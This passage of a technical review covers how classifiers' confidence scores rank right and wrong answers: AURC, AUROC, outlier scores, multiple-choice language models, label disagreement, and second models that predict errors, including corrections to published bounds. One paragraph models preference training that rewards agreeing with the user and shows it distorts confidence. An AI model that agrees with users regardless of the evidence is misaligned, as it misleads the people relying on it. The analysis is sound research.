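where $a$ is the accuracy. This is half the chance that, of two answers drawn at random, both are wrong, or one is wrong and has the higher confidence. Subtracting the second term removes what a perfect ranking would leave. Dividing the rest by $a(1-a)$ gives one minus the AUROC, so within AUGRC the contributions of accuracy and ranking are easy to tell apart.

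Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. Deep Gamblers, scored by its reserve, had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than a dropout average scored by its entropy, but a worse AURC. Four of its 446 mistakes caused the main peaks in its risk curve up to 27% coverage. The images behind the most confident mistakes were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Where the label was wrong, the network's correct prediction was counted as a confident mistake, which made its AURC much worse.

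The choice of measure also affects larger comparisons. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by AURC and by AUGRC, using 500 random resamples of each test set to make sure the rankings were stable. The top three differed between the two measures on five of the datasets.

AUGRC also weights coverages in a way that does not suit every user. A user who acts on only the three most confident answers would do better with S, which gets all three right, than with R. AURC reflects that user's interests better, provided the labels are correct. The more accurate model in the share-price example also still scores better on AUGRC, at 0.025 against 0.18. When the user knows the required accuracy, the coverage available at that accuracy is more informative than any average over thresholds. On ImageNet, for example, EfficientNet-V2-XL has a better AURC than a small Vision Transformer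 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, but the Vision Transformer exceeds 95% accuracy at any coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL does not exceed it at any coverage.

#### Can more mistakes improve AUROC?

AUROC is also flawed, because it can rise when a classifier makes more mistakes. Suppose a classifier gives ten answers, and only the eighth most confident is wrong. Its AUROC is 78%, because two of the nine right answers rank below the mistake. If the ninth and tenth answers were also wrong, with every confidence unchanged, accuracy would fall from 90% to 70%, but AUROC would rise to 100% because every right answer would rank above every wrong one.

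Galil and colleagues reply that the new classifier's confidence does separate right answers from wrong ones better, since its seven most confident answers are now the seven it gets right. They also consider the case artificial, because a network that changed its answers would rarely keep the same confidences. Among their 523 networks, the less accurate ones did not tend to have higher AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues still see a risk for methods that alter training, because a method that makes a classifier worse may add easily detected mistakes. Comparisons of such methods by AUROC should therefore always report accuracy too.

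### Why outlier scores miss ordinary errors

Researchers have developed many scores to detect inputs from outside the training classes. Zhu and colleagues found that these scores are worse than softmax confidence at catching ordinary mistakes. The table shows how well each score separated right from wrong answers on ordinary test images, as AUROC in per cent.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
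|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.13 | 93.14 | 84.91 | 88.50 |
| Largest logit | 85.00 | 90.60 | 77.73 | 85.62 |
| Energy | 84.72 | 90.47 | 76.80 | 85.05 |
| ReAct | 79.86 | 92.16 | 74.87 | 85.43 |
| ODIN | 79.45 | 74.70 | 68.95 | 81.02 |

ReAct limits unusually large activations before computing a score, and ODIN combines a temperature with a small change to the input. None of these scores requires retraining. The ResNet's accuracy is the same in every row, so its lower AUROCs come entirely from a worse ranking of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern with two ResNets on ImageNet.

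The first two outlier scores show what goes wrong. The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and softmax confidence is linked to both scores by

$$\log \hat{p} = z_{\text{top}} - \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The first term on the right is the largest logit and the second is the energy score. Softmax confidence depends on the difference between them, which measures how far the winning class is ahead. Either score alone also depends on the overall level of the logits. For example, the largest logit and energy score are 10 and 10.3 for an input with logits (10, 9, 0), and 5 and 5.01 for one with logits (5, 0, 0). Both scores are higher for the first input, although its top two classes are much closer together. Softmax confidence is lower for the first input, at 0.73 compared with 0.99 for the second.

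A high overall level can be useful evidence that an input resembles the training data, but that is a different question from whether the answer is right. Zhu and colleagues make this precise by comparing the best possible rule for each task. To avoid mistakes on ordinary inputs when a rejection costs $c$ and an error costs 1, a system should accept an input if

$$\max_y \Pr(y \mid x) \ge 1 - c$$

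To reject outliers, it should accept an input if

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} > \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi}$$

where the two densities describe how common such an input is among ordinary inputs and among outliers, and $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are ordinary. The first rule depends on the competition between classes and the second on how typical the input is.

For example, suppose each input is a single number, and two equally common classes follow bell curves centred at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1. An input at 0 is equally likely to come from either class, so any answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, while an input at 5 almost certainly belongs to the second class. But ordinary inputs are about 24 times as dense at 0 as at 5. If outliers are spread evenly, the outlier rule therefore accepts an input at 0 before one at 5, despite the higher chance of error.

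The rules can also agree, as when an outlier lies between two classes and has low softmax confidence. This is why softmax confidence works as a baseline for both tasks. The specialised scores help with outliers far beyond one of the classes, which can have very high softmax confidence. In their tests, Jaeger and colleagues found that the largest logit was better than softmax confidence at rejecting house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10, but worse at detecting mistakes on CIFAR-10.

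### Joint tests of mistakes and outliers

If the two tasks need different rules, a system can use two scores. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes accepting an answer only when one score indicates that the input is ordinary and another indicates that the answer is likely to be right. Each score has its own threshold. Softmax confidence can still serve as the score for correctness, alongside a separate outlier score.

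They measure the result with DS-F1, where DS stands for double scoring. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ordinary and correctly classified. Recall is the number of such inputs divided by the number of all ordinary inputs. DS-F1 is the best value of

$$\frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

over all pairs of thresholds. Suppose a test has 100 ordinary inputs, 80 of which the classifier gets right, and 50 outliers. If the system accepts 70 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 5 outliers, precision is 70/80 and recall is 70/100, which gives 0.78. Perfect scores would accept exactly the 80 right answers and reach 0.89. They could not reach 1 because recall cannot exceed accuracy, so DS-F1 rewards accuracy just as AURC does.

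An example from Li and colleagues shows why a joint test can be useful. They trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, one normally and one with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes the labels. CutMix slightly improved accuracy and made it easier to reject handwritten digits as outliers. But it worsened AURC on ordinary images, even though higher accuracy lowers AURC if the ranking stays as good. Ordinary training did better on both joint measures, DS-F1 and a two-score version of AURC.

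In wider tests, Li and colleagues found that adding an outlier score to softmax confidence helped considerably when the outliers were very different from the training data, but little when they were similar. The measure itself also guarantees part of any gain. DS-F1 uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, and the second threshold can always be set so low that it rejects nothing. Adding a second score can therefore never reduce DS-F1, even if that score is pure noise. A fairer test would choose both thresholds on separate data, so that a useless second score could lower the result.

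### Language models that choose among fixed answers

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions is also a classifier. If the answer must be one of four letters, users can apply softmax to the logits of those letters alone and take the largest probability as the model's confidence. They can also prompt the model to state its confidence in words, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right.

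The available results for these option probabilities resemble those for image classifiers. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests of Gemma 3, temperature scaling again lowered ECE without improving the ranking. Relative to a random ranking, the Gemma models' excess AURC falls between that of VGG16 and that of EfficientNet-V2-XL on ImageNet. Option probabilities therefore help predict errors, but a better confidence score could improve the ranking considerably.

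Stated confidence can also do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones if the model uses only a few round numbers, because many answers get the same score. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for 80 answers, of which 70 are right, and 70% for 20 answers, of which 10 are right. The ECE is 0.06, which looks acceptable, but half of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, and the AUROC is only 69%. The 2026 finding that stated confidence changes too little as questions get harder suggests a similar problem, because a score that hardly responds to difficulty cannot separate easy questions from hard ones.

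Probes work like ConfidNet, but they are less likely to run short of mistakes to learn from, since even the larger Gemma model got about a quarter of the MMLU questions wrong. A probe can still learn the peculiarities of one set of questions, so a fair comparison with option probabilities should also test the probe on questions about other subjects.

#### Preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model towards replies that people rate highly. A common form maximises the average rating minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. If training reached the best possible solution, the new probability of each option would be

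$$p_k \;\propto\; p_k^{(0)}\, e^{r_k/\beta}$$

where $p_k^{(0)}$ is its original probability and $r_k$ its rating. What this does to calibration depends on the ratings.

Suppose a calibrated model gives two options probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, or odds of 4 to 1. If the ratings simply favour the option to which the model already gives the higher probability, training might square the odds on every question. In this example, the odds would become 16 to 1 and the confidence would rise to 0.94. The model would then be overconfident, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2 would restore the original probabilities exactly.

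Now suppose the ratings favour agreement with the user, and the user's guesses contain no information about the right answer. Agreement multiplies the odds of the user's option by 4. When the user suggests the model's preferred option, the model's confidence in it rises from 0.80 to 0.94. When the user suggests the other option, that confidence falls to 0.50. The model's original answer is right 80% of the time in both cases. Temperature scaling cannot correct this, because it can change the 0.94 but not the 0.50.

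Real preference training may do some of each. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* reports greater grouping loss in models after instruction tuning, a related stage of training. No function of the confidence alone can reduce grouping loss, so a single temperature is unlikely to repair all the damage from such training, even when it brings ECE close to zero.

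## What limits any measure of difficulty

For most classifiers, no confidence score could put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from that ideal the selective-classification gap. At coverage $c$, the gap $\Delta(c)$ is the ideal selective accuracy minus the real one, and excess AURC is its average over all coverages. The researchers trace the gap to five sources:

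| Source | What goes wrong | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The input does not settle the label | Repeated labels, losses that tolerate wrong labels |
| Weak model | The classifier's answer is worse than the best possible one | Larger or pretrained models, distillation |
| Wrong ranking | Confidence does not follow the chance of being right | Ensembles, scores that use the network's features |
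| Finite sample | Measured accuracies and thresholds vary by chance | More held-out data |
| Training and shift | Training stops short of the best weights, or new data differ from the training data | Better optimisation, adapting to the new data |

Suppose a digit classifier meets three kinds of input. Clear digits make up 70% of inputs, and it always gets them right. Sloppy digits make up another 20%, and its answer has a 60% chance of being right, though no classifier could do better. The last 10% are barred 7s, which it always misreads. Its accuracy is 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82, so the ideal classifier would make no mistakes at 80% coverage.

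No score computed from the input can achieve this, because nothing in a sloppy digit shows whether its writer meant a 4 or a 9. The best possible score ranks inputs by the correctness posterior $\eta_h$, the chance that the classifier's answer is right. Accepting the top 80% of inputs in this ranking keeps all the clear digits and half of the sloppy ones, for an accuracy of 0.76/0.80 = 95%. The ranking's AUROC is 97% rather than 100% because right and wrong answers on sloppy digits get the same score.

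Now suppose the softmax confidence is 0.99 on both clear digits and barred 7s, and 0.60 on sloppy digits. At 80% coverage, the classifier accepts every barred 7, and its accuracy drops to 0.70/0.80 = 87.5%. Label noise accounts for 5 points of the 12.5-point gap, and wrong ranking accounts for the other 7.5. But a model that read barred 7s correctly would close the whole gap without a new score, because it could fill the 80% with clear digits and barred 7s and make no mistakes.

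### A flaw in the published bound

Rabanser and Papernot turn this account into a theorem, which they state for two classes. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the label of input $x$ is 1. Let $A_c$ be the inputs that the classifier accepts at coverage $c$, and $A_c^\star$ the equally large set with the highest $\eta_h$. The first two sources become

$$\varepsilon_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[1 - \max(\eta, 1-\eta) \mid A_c\bigr], \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\eta_h - \eta| \mid A_c\bigr]$$

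The ranking term, $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$, is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs: the average of $\eta_h$ over $A_c^\star$ minus its average over $A_c$.

The theorem that $\Delta(c)$ is at most the sum of these three terms is false as printed in the paper's October 2025 version. The counterexample and the repair below are not from the paper.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 for every input and the classifier always answers 1. It is right 10% of the time, so at 10% coverage the ideal accuracy is 1, the real accuracy is 0.1 and the gap is 0.9. The noise term is 0.1. The ranking term is zero because all inputs are equally hard, and the model term is zero because $\eta_h$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1. The three terms add up to 0.1, far below the gap of 0.9.

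The error is in the model term, which compares the chance that the answer is right with the chance that the label is 1. These are equal whenever the classifier answers 1, however bad that answer is. The problem is harder to see in the longer proof in the paper's appendix. One step averages the difference between $\eta_h$ and actual correctness over the accepted inputs. This average is zero by the definition of $\eta_h$, but the proof treats it as the noise and model terms. The proof also assumes that the share of inputs with $\eta_h = 1$ is at least as large as the accuracy, but the counterexample has no such inputs.

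Replacing $|\eta_h - \eta|$ with $\max(\eta, 1-\eta) - \eta_h$ repairs the bound. The new term measures how much worse the classifier's answer is than the best possible one. In the counterexample it is 0.8, and the sum is exactly 0.9. The new bound holds in general because the noise and model terms now add up to the selective risk, $\mathbb{E}[1 - \eta_h \mid A_c]$, which the gap can never exceed.

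The repaired bound therefore holds even without the ranking term, and including that term counts some errors twice. In the digit example (with the largest class probability in place of $\max(\eta, 1-\eta)$), the noise term is 0, the model term is 0.125 and the ranking term is 0.075. The three terms sum to 0.20, but the gap is only 0.125.

Averaging the noise and model terms over $A_c^\star$ instead of $A_c$ removes the double counting. For any coverage up to the classifier's accuracy, the split is then exact:

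$$\Delta(c) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[1 - \max(\eta, 1-\eta) \mid A_c^\star\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\eta, 1-\eta) - \eta_h \mid A_c^\star\bigr] + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$$

For the digits, the exact split gives 0.05 for noise, 0 for the model and 0.075 for ranking. It counts the barred 7s under ranking, while the repaired bound counts them under the model. Both are reasonable, since either a better model or a better score would help, so a user cannot tell from the size of each term which to improve. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the gap is hard to assign to any one source because the sources interact.

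Their finite-sample term, $C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ for $n$ test inputs and a failure probability $\delta$, is also too simple, because it is the same at every coverage. At 10% coverage, a test set of 1,000 inputs leaves only 100 accepted answers. If the true selective accuracy is 90%, the standard error is 3 points, compared with 0.9 points at full coverage with the same accuracy. Setting the threshold on a finite sample adds more noise. If a user sets it on 500 held-out inputs to reach 80% coverage, the actual coverage will typically miss the target by about 1.8 points.

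### Experiments on noise and model capacity

The qualitative account does not depend on the theorem, and Rabanser and Papernot test the account by varying one source at a time. On artificial data made of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, selective accuracy fell as they added noise and the crescents spread into each other. They also tested CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which add labels from human annotators to the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Selective accuracy was lower on the images with the most disagreement over the label.

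They also report excess AURC for the smaller Gemma 3 model on MMLU, which was 0.107 on all the questions, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ranking scores at most 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the model's confidence was not much better than chance at finding errors. The score on the easiest questions is weaker evidence about ranking, because a model that got 98.2% of them right would score 0.018 even with a random ranking. The researchers chose the quarters by how far people and language models agreed, so some of the "noisy" questions may have clear answers that language models find hard.

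A test of model capacity compared logistic regression, which can only separate the crescents with a straight line, with a small neural network, which can separate them with a curve. The neural network had the smaller gap. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, larger networks also came closer to their ideal curves than a small convolutional network did. Part of this improvement probably comes from higher accuracy rather than better ranking, as with the two Gemma models.

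The gap also widened when the test data differed from the training data. The researchers sheared, rotated and shifted the crescents, corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs with blur, noise and other effects, and tested a cancer detector on tissue scans from a different hospital. Selective accuracy fell further below the ideal curve as the changes became stronger.

### When people disagree about the label

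The difficulty of an ambiguous input depends on how its correct label is decided. Suppose 60% of readers see a 4 in a sloppy digit and 40% see a 9. If the label comes from one random reader, the answer 4 has a 60% chance of being right, so the ideal confidence is 0.60. If the label comes from a majority vote of 51 readers, the chance is about 93% and the ideal confidence rises to 0.93, even though the image and the network's answer are the same.

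Datasets with many labels per input show this disagreement. CIFAR-10H has an average of 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments for each of its questions, which ask whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The questions come from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used both datasets to test whether a temperature fitted to single labels also makes the probabilities match the spread of human answers. For comparison, Dogah fitted a second temperature to the human distributions on half of the test data and evaluated both temperatures on the other half. The table shows ECE against the majority label and the Brier score against the human distribution. In each pair, the first figure is for the single-label temperature and the second is for the human-distribution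 temperature.

| Data | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, majority label | Brier score, human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-50 | 88.6 | 0.020 → 0.022 | 0.139 → 0.136 |
| ChaosNLI, from SNLI | DistilBERT | 74.8 | 0.091 → 0.130 | 0.184 → 0.140 |
| ChaosNLI, from SNLI | BERT-base | 71.2 | 0.108 → 0.099 | 0.206 → 0.156 |
| ChaosNLI, from SNLI | BERT-large | 53.4 | 0.155 → 0.060 | 0.318 → 0.265 |
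| ChaosNLI, from MNLI | DistilBERT | 50.1 | 0.241 → 0.041 | 0.302 → 0.169 |
| ChaosNLI, from MNLI | BERT-base | 53.1 | 0.204 → 0.054 | 0.284 → 0.165 |
| ChaosNLI, from MNLI | BERT-large | 52.3 | 0.149 → 0.054 | 0.232 → 0.158 |

The temperature fitted to human label distributions was always higher than the one fitted to single labels, by a factor of about 1.3 on the photographs in CIFAR-10H and 2.2 to 3.5 on the language questions in ChaosNLI. Matching human opinion therefore required lower confidence. The Brier score improved a lot on the language questions but barely changed on the photographs, probably because people rarely disagree about what a photograph shows. Isotonic regression gave similar results.

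However, the ECE column suggests that disagreement explains only part of the improvement on language. In five of the six ChaosNLI rows, the temperature from human distributions also gave better calibration against the majority label. The temperature from single labels was therefore wrong for these questions even by the usual standard, probably because Dogah fitted it to ordinary questions and ChaosNLI questions are unusually ambiguous. Fitting a third temperature to the majority labels of ChaosNLI would separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the change in question type.

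Dogah also argues that the mismatch grows with model size, but the evidence is thin. On the SNLI questions, the improvement in Brier score rose only from 0.045 to 0.053 as models got larger, while their accuracy fell by 21 points. On the MNLI questions, the order reversed. Dogah sets that result aside because accuracy was near chance, although random guessing among three answers would be correct about 33% of the time, not 50%.

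None of this shows whether confidence tracks human disagreement across individual inputs. A single temperature adjusts the overall level of confidence, and a better average match can hide a poor match on individual inputs. A direct test would check whether, among images the network classifies correctly, its confidence is lower where more annotators chose another label. Neither Dogah nor Rabanser and Papernot report such a test.

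Even if confidence perfectly tracked how hard people find an input, it would not catch every error. In the digit example, confidence was 0.60 where readers split 60 to 40 and close to 1 where they agreed. People read barred 7s easily, so all of them were accepted, including any the classifier misread.

### Confident errors on clear inputs

Mistakes on barred 7s belong to a wider class, in which a network is confidently wrong about an input that any person would get right. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) lists biased training data, overfitting and changes in the data after training among the causes. In one of its examples, drawn from earlier work, a classifier trained on pictures of dark dogs and light cats confidently classifies light dogs as cats, because coat colour was enough to separate the two animals in training.

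Some confident errors are to be expected even from a calibrated classifier, and finding them reveals no particular weakness. Bennette and colleagues therefore compare the number of errors in a set $Q$ of checked answers with the number that the confidences imply:

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers in } Q}{\sum_{i \in Q} (1 - \hat{p}_i)}$$

For a calibrated classifier, a random sample has a standardized discovery ratio of about 1. A search that reaches a much higher ratio has found inputs that are harder than the classifier's confidence implies.

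In the digit example, 87.5% of the answers on clear digits and barred 7s together are right, so recalibration would give both the same confidence of 0.875. The network would then be perfectly calibrated, and a random 100 of these answers would contain about 12.5 errors, as expected. It would still have a blind spot, because a search that picked out 100 barred 7s would find 100 errors, a ratio of 8 to the expected 12.5.

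Bennette and colleagues search for answers that are unusually easy to overturn. For each image, they use only the network's predicted labels to find a small change to the pixels that makes the network give a different answer. They then compare the size of this change with the typical size for images with similar confidence. They expect errors among the images that need much less change than usual, because the network may have relied on fragile features there. They report that the search found errors at a higher rate than confidence implied. They had applied temperature scaling to every classifier beforehand so that general overconfidence would not add to this difference.

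Temperature scaling does not fully rule out general overconfidence, especially if the searched images differ from those used to fit the temperature. Comparing the search results with a random sample of the same images would show how much of a high ratio comes from the search.

### Measures of difficulty that need the right answer

Researchers also measure how hard individual examples are to study training or clean up a dataset. Many of these measures require the true label, so they can't replace softmax confidence for new inputs, whose labels are unknown.

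| Measure | How it works | Needs the true label of the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Training-history map | Plots the average and the spread of the true class's probability over the course of training | Yes |
| Consistency across training runs | Counts how many separately trained networks get the example right when it is left out of their training data | Yes |
| Agreement across training runs | Counts how many separately trained networks give the same answer | No |
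| Agreement with earlier versions | Counts how many saved versions of a network give its final answer | No |
| Prediction depth | Finds the layer from which the example's nearest training examples keep pointing to the network's final answer | No |

Difficulty can be measured on new inputs without labels by counting how many networks agree instead of how many are correct, but the two measures can give opposite results. The members of a deep ensemble may all read a barred 7 as a 2, in which case the image counts as very hard by correctness but very easy by agreement. If six of ten networks read a sloppy 4 as a 4 and the other four read it as a 9, both measures give six out of ten.

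Prediction depth has a similar weakness. It is the earliest layer at which the most common label among an input's nearest training examples matches the network's final answer, in that layer and every later one. A shallow depth suggests an easy input. But if a barred 7 lies among the 2s from the earliest layers onwards, its depth is shallow, so it looks easy even though the network misclassifies it as a 2.

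*Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) uses the training history at test time by combining the predictions of versions of the network saved during training. The paper reports better trade-offs between accuracy and coverage than earlier methods on image classification, regression and time series. For a new input, the saved versions can show that the network's answer was unstable during training, but not whether it is correct.

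Measures that need the true label can still help with unlabelled inputs. One can compute them on labelled examples and train a second model to predict them from the input alone, as ConfidNet does with the true-class probability. How well this works depends on whether the classifier's errors follow a pattern the second model can learn.

### Can a second model predict the errors?

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for two-class classifiers. A loss predictor is a second model that estimates the classifier's loss on each input. The natural baseline is the loss that the classifier's own probabilities imply. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this baseline is one minus the confidence.

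The second model's advantage is how much lower its squared error is than the baseline's. Let $Z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $s$ be the confidence, and let $u$ be the second model's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Then

$$\text{Adv} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Z - s)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Z - u)^2\bigr]$$

The best possible second model would output $\eta_h$, and its advantage would be $\mathbb{E}[(s - \eta_h)^2]$. This is exactly calibration loss plus grouping loss.

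Gollakota and colleagues connect the advantage to multicalibration, which requires a classifier to be calibrated within many groups of inputs as well as overall. For a class $\mathcal{C}$ of functions $c$ that weight the inputs, the multicalibration error of a predicted probability $p$ is

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \bigl|\, \mathbb{E}[(y - p)\, c] \,\bigr|$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of available loss predictors, their main theorem states that

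$$\tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\mathcal{F}} \text{Adv} \;\le\; \text{MCE} \;\le\; \sqrt{\max_{\mathcal{F}'} \text{Adv}}$$

where $\mathcal{F}'$ also contains mixtures of the baseline with members of $\mathcal{F}$. The weights in $\mathcal{C}$ come from the differences between each loss predictor and the baseline. So if a second model beats the baseline, the inputs on which they differ show where the classifier is miscalibrated. Conversely, a group on which the classifier is miscalibrated can be used to build a loss predictor that beats the baseline.

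The second model's findings depend on the information it receives. It can find only ordinary miscalibration if it receives just the predicted probability, but adding the classifier's input lets it find groups of inputs whose probabilities are too high or too low. It can also use the network's internal features or information from elsewhere.

The choice of loss also limits what a measure of difficulty can detect. Under squared error, a prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whether the label is 0 or 1. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 therefore predicts its own loss perfectly, even if 90% of the labels are 1. Gollakota and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest using several losses with different blind spots.

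Tests of the theory used two tables of customer records, one about credit defaults and one about bank marketing. They covered six kinds of classifier and four kinds of loss predictor, and measured calibration within 13 groups of customers in one dataset and 15 in the other. The loss predictors' advantage was larger when the worst-calibrated group had a larger calibration error. For logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were well calibrated, the advantage was negligible even within groups. These are small tabular tasks, so the results may not carry over to image classifiers.

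#### What a failed second model proves

If no model in a class can beat the classifier's confidence, then no pattern that the class can express would improve that confidence by much, but the confidence may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose every answer has an 80% chance of being right and a confidence of 0.80, as with scorer P if its errors are pure chance. No second model can do better, yet at 80% coverage the ideal accuracy is 100% and the real accuracy is 80%, a gap of 20 points. Rabanser and Papernot are therefore wrong to call a classifier "effectively oracle-optimal" when a second model cannot improve on its confidence. The classifier may have the best ranking available from the input, but label noise can keep that ranking far from ideal.

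They also claim that the ranking term is at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{Adv}}$ at every coverage, where Adv is the largest advantage in the class. The proof drops a factor of $1/c$, which matters at low coverage. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are always right and the rest are right half the time. The model gives every answer a confidence of about 0.50, but slightly lower for the always-right ones. At 1% coverage, the best ranking has an accuracy of 100% and the model's ranking has 50%, so the ranking term is 0.5. Even the best possible second model has an advantage of only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, so the claimed bound is 0.07.

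A correct version, which is not in the paper, uses the advantage of the best possible second model:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{Adv}_{\text{best}}}{c}}$$

The bound holds because the accepted inputs have the highest confidences, so accuracy lost through ranking must come from differences between confidence and $\eta_h$. With an advantage of 0.01, the bound on the ranking term is 0.16 at 80% coverage and 0.63 at 5%. A small advantage therefore doesn't rule out a large loss of accuracy for someone who acts only on the most confident answers.

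A large advantage also doesn't prove that the ranking is poor. Scorer Q assigned a confidence of 0.99 to right answers and 0.85 to wrong ones, so it ranked them perfectly. A second model that mapped these two confidences to 1 and 0 would have an advantage of 0.1446, all of it from better calibration. To test ranking more fairly, one could recalibrate the classifier's confidence first, then compare its AUROC with that of the second model.

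A second model may also fail because it has too little data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar estimate local miscalibration by averaging over similar inputs, and show that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours. If answers in some region are right 80% of the time but have a confidence of 0.85, the region needs 256 labelled examples for the difference of 0.05 to be twice its standard error. In the paper's tests on artificial data, the method recovered local miscalibration well except where it was small and changed direction over short distances.

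Finally, errors that look random from one source of information may be predictable from another. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a network that screens X-rays for a disease. The hospital may also have the patient's medical history and a doctor's observations. Even if nothing in the X-ray can improve the network's confidence, a simple second model with access to these records may be able to identify which of the network's answers are likely to be wrong.
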